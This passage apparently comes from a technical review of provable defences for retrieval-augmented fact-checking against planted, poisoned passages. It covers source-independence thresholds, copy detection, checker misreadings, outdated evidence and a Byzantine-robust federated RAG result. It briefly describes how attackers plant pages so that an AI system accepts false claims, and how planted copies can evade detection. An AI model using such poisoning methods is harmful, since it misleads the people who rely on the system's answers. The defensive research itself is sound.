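Suppose the six passages giving 1932 consist of an encyclopedia entry, three pages copied from it and two independent pages. Corrupting the encyclopedia before the others copy it spoils four passages, and the two independent pages require one corruption each, so m = 3, which is just enough for k′ = 2. If one of the independent pages turned out to be a copy too, m would fall to 2 and the claim would fail. An approximate calculation can overestimate m, so a safe system needs the exact value or a lower bound.

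The publisher's identity matters as well as the text's origin. He and Yu count two records as independent if they trace back to different original sources. Pandey and colleagues show that counting original sources isn't enough, because one compromised publisher can issue two original reports. They give each authenticated publisher a single vote, which requires signatures or another way to stop an attacker from inventing publishers.

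Few facts have this much independent support. Pandey and colleagues examined 70,966 people, companies and other entities on sanctions lists. After they merged lists from the same jurisdiction or body, 74.6% of the entities were listed by only one authority. At most 25.4% had the two authorities needed for k = 1, and at most 14.9% had the three needed for k = 2. These are upper limits because different authorities may rely on shared information.

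They found a similar problem in software. Of 450 packages, 16% appeared to have three independent records of which code repository they came from. But two of the three depended on GitHub in every case, so no package had three independent records. Refusals from this cause would add to those from the checker, which were already severe in Yingyan He's building-regulations experiment.

When nobody has recorded who copied whom, a system can try to infer it. *Data Fusion* (2015), a study of conflicting databases, gives an example in which two sources copy a third, and a simple majority vote is wrong about the affiliations of three researchers. Independent sources often agree on true values but seldom make the same mistakes, so many shared errors suggest copying. These estimates help against careless copying, but an attacker can avoid detection by making the planted pages agree only on the one false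 date and on true facts.

Language models can also judge whether sources are independent. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) instructs a model to accept an agent's citations only if they trace to at least two distinct origins. This resembles the k′ + 1 rule with k′ = 1, but the model's judgement has no error bound.

### Misreadings of honest text

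The checker's errors about honest passages still matter, although its errors about planted ones no longer do. Suppose an honest passage contains the sentence "By 1952 the bridge was open to traffic", and the checker counts it as support for 1952. With the two planted passages, the false year now has three supporting passages, which is enough for it to pass.

If the checker has a 1% chance of making such a mistake on each of eight honest passages, a false claim backed by two planted passages has at most an 8% chance of passing. If the attacker backs eight false claims in one answer and the system judges each separately, there are 64 chances for a misreading, and the chance that at least one false claim passes is at most 64%.

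Raising the threshold by one passage would require two misreadings of the same claim. If these were independent, the 8% would fall to about 0.3%. But they are unlikely to be independent, because honest pages about one bridge often use similar sentences.

The attacker can't rewrite the honest passages but can influence which claims the language model drafts. A useful bound would therefore have to cover every false claim an attacker might introduce, with the honest text held fixed. Word-substitution certificates have roughly this form, but they cover only synonyms, so they would not cover a claim that changes 1932 to 1952.

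For the same reason, Pandey and colleagues treat the model that reads the sources as a shared point of failure. In a further test, they checked 654 readings of honest documents for each of six configurations, and no two readings in the same case agreed on a wrong value. The documents were synthetic payment records, which are easier to read consistently than web pages.

### When newer evidence is missing

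Leaving out a passage doesn't invalidate the k′ + 1 proof, because missing text can't undo an entailment. But a page that was true when written can later become false. Three honest pages may report that the bridge is closed for repairs, but the retriever may miss the announcement that it has reopened. The claim that the bridge is closed then passes, although it is no longer true.

The system can keep its guarantee by adding a date, as in "The bridge was closed on 3 March." To guarantee that the bridge is closed *now*, the system also needs something like a coverage contract for later announcements.

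*Socrates-RAG* proves a result that depends on the same condition. It calls a set of documents decisive if they uniquely entail the right answer under the system's fixed rules. If some sequence of at most B searches finds the whole set, the system gives the right answer. The theorem does not show how to tell whether such a sequence exists for a real question.

### The combined statement

With the threshold set at k′ + h + 1, the argument gives an end-to-end bound. The probability that the system accepts a false answer is at most the sum of four probabilities:

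- The claims together do not entail the answer.
- The attacker controls more than k′ retrieved passages.
- More than h honest passages share the same false claim.
- The checker accepts a false claim from an honest passage that does not entail it.

If none of these events happens, a false claim can have support from at most k′ passages from the attacker and h from honest mistakes (including outdated pages and pages that copied planted text), one fewer than it needs to be accepted. Each of the four limits must hold for every attacker in the declared class, including one who picks the false claim that honest pages already repeat or that the checker is most likely to misread. Nobody has established all four limits for a working RAG system.

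### An end-to-end result for a list of answers

Dubey, Guha and Huo (2026) use no entailment checker in *Byzantine-Robust Federated RAG via Aligned Calibration and Fixed-Membership Conformal Prediction*. They consider organisations, such as hospitals, that can't pool their documents. Each organisation, called a node, searches its own collection and scores every answer on a fixed list. A central hub combines the scores and returns a set of answers. Up to A nodes may report anything, both when the hub calibrates its cutoff on questions with known answers and when a new question arrives.

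The hub doesn't know which nodes are honest, so it considers every group that could be. With 16 nodes and A = 2, there are 137 such groups. For each group, the hub uses that group's calibration scores to set a cutoff and compares it with the same group's average score for each answer. It keeps an answer if at least one group supports it. The honest nodes are one of the groups, so dishonest reports can't remove an answer that the honest nodes support. The theorem states that

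Pr[the set contains the correct answer] ≥ 1 − α

If the number of bad nodes is itself random, the guarantee weakens by at most the probability that more than A are bad.

We can turn this into soundness about truth by accepting an answer only when the set contains no others. A false answer can then pass only if the correct one is missing, which happens with probability at most α. In tests with the older model Qwen2.5-14B, α = 10% and two of 16 nodes corrupt, the set contained a single answer for 83% of science questions from OpenBookQA and 63% of medical questions. The theorem allows errors on 10% of all questions, so up to about 12% of the accepted science answers and 16% of the accepted medical answers could be wrong.

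Dubey and colleagues also prove that corrupt nodes within the budget can't make the method miss a correct answer that the honest nodes alone would have found. Ordinary conformal factuality lacks this protection.

The result still doesn't cover the bridge example. It requires a fixed list of answers, authenticated nodes, new questions exchangeable with the calibration questions, and a separate collection for each node. If all 16 nodes searched the open web, one planted page could mislead them all at once, exceeding any useful budget.

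### Few results about whole systems

The survey by Kekatos and colleagues shows that little research addresses complete checking systems. They searched four databases for research connecting formal methods with fact-checking, followed citations in both directions, and stopped at the end of August 2026. They sorted 121 works by what they formalise and recorded whether each applied a method directly to information integrity or offered a method from another field.

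| What the work formalises | Direct applications | Methods from other fields | Background | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the claim | 13 | 2 | 5 | 20 |
| the reasoning | 9 | 21 | 7 | 37 |
| the checking system | 4 | 21 | 13 | 38 |
| the spread of claims | 4 | 12 | 5 | 21 |
| regulation | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 |

They found 4 methods applied directly to the checking system and 21 that researchers could bring in from elsewhere. Only 1 of the 4 produces a certificate that covers every attack in a declared set, compared with 11 of the 21.

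Kekatos and colleagues found no framework that combines guarantees about components into a statement about the whole system. As a first step, they suggest giving each component a contract that states what it assumes about its input and what it guarantees about its output. The four-part bound above would need such contracts for the splitter, the retriever, the sources and the checker.

The survey's search was not exhaustive, and its authors warn that not finding something doesn't prove that it doesn't exist. The papers by Pandey and colleagues and by Dubey and colleagues both appeared in September 2026, just after the cutoff. In November, Jenkins and Cardei still left the calibration of verdicts and the extension to complete long answers for future work.

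Kekatos and colleagues also found no shared benchmark for such guarantees. The standard fact-checking collections don't include correct derivations, sets of permitted attacks or records of where evidence came from. A system that proves its verdict therefore gets the same score as one that guesses the same verdict. OpenFactCheck, a framework for building and comparing fact-checkers, ranks them by accuracy, speed and cost. Kekatos and colleagues propose adding a score for whether each derivation is valid.

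That score would test the checker's reasoning but not the assumptions about sources. A benchmark for the k′ + h + 1 rule would also have to record which passages are planted, which honest ones are wrong and which copy one another.
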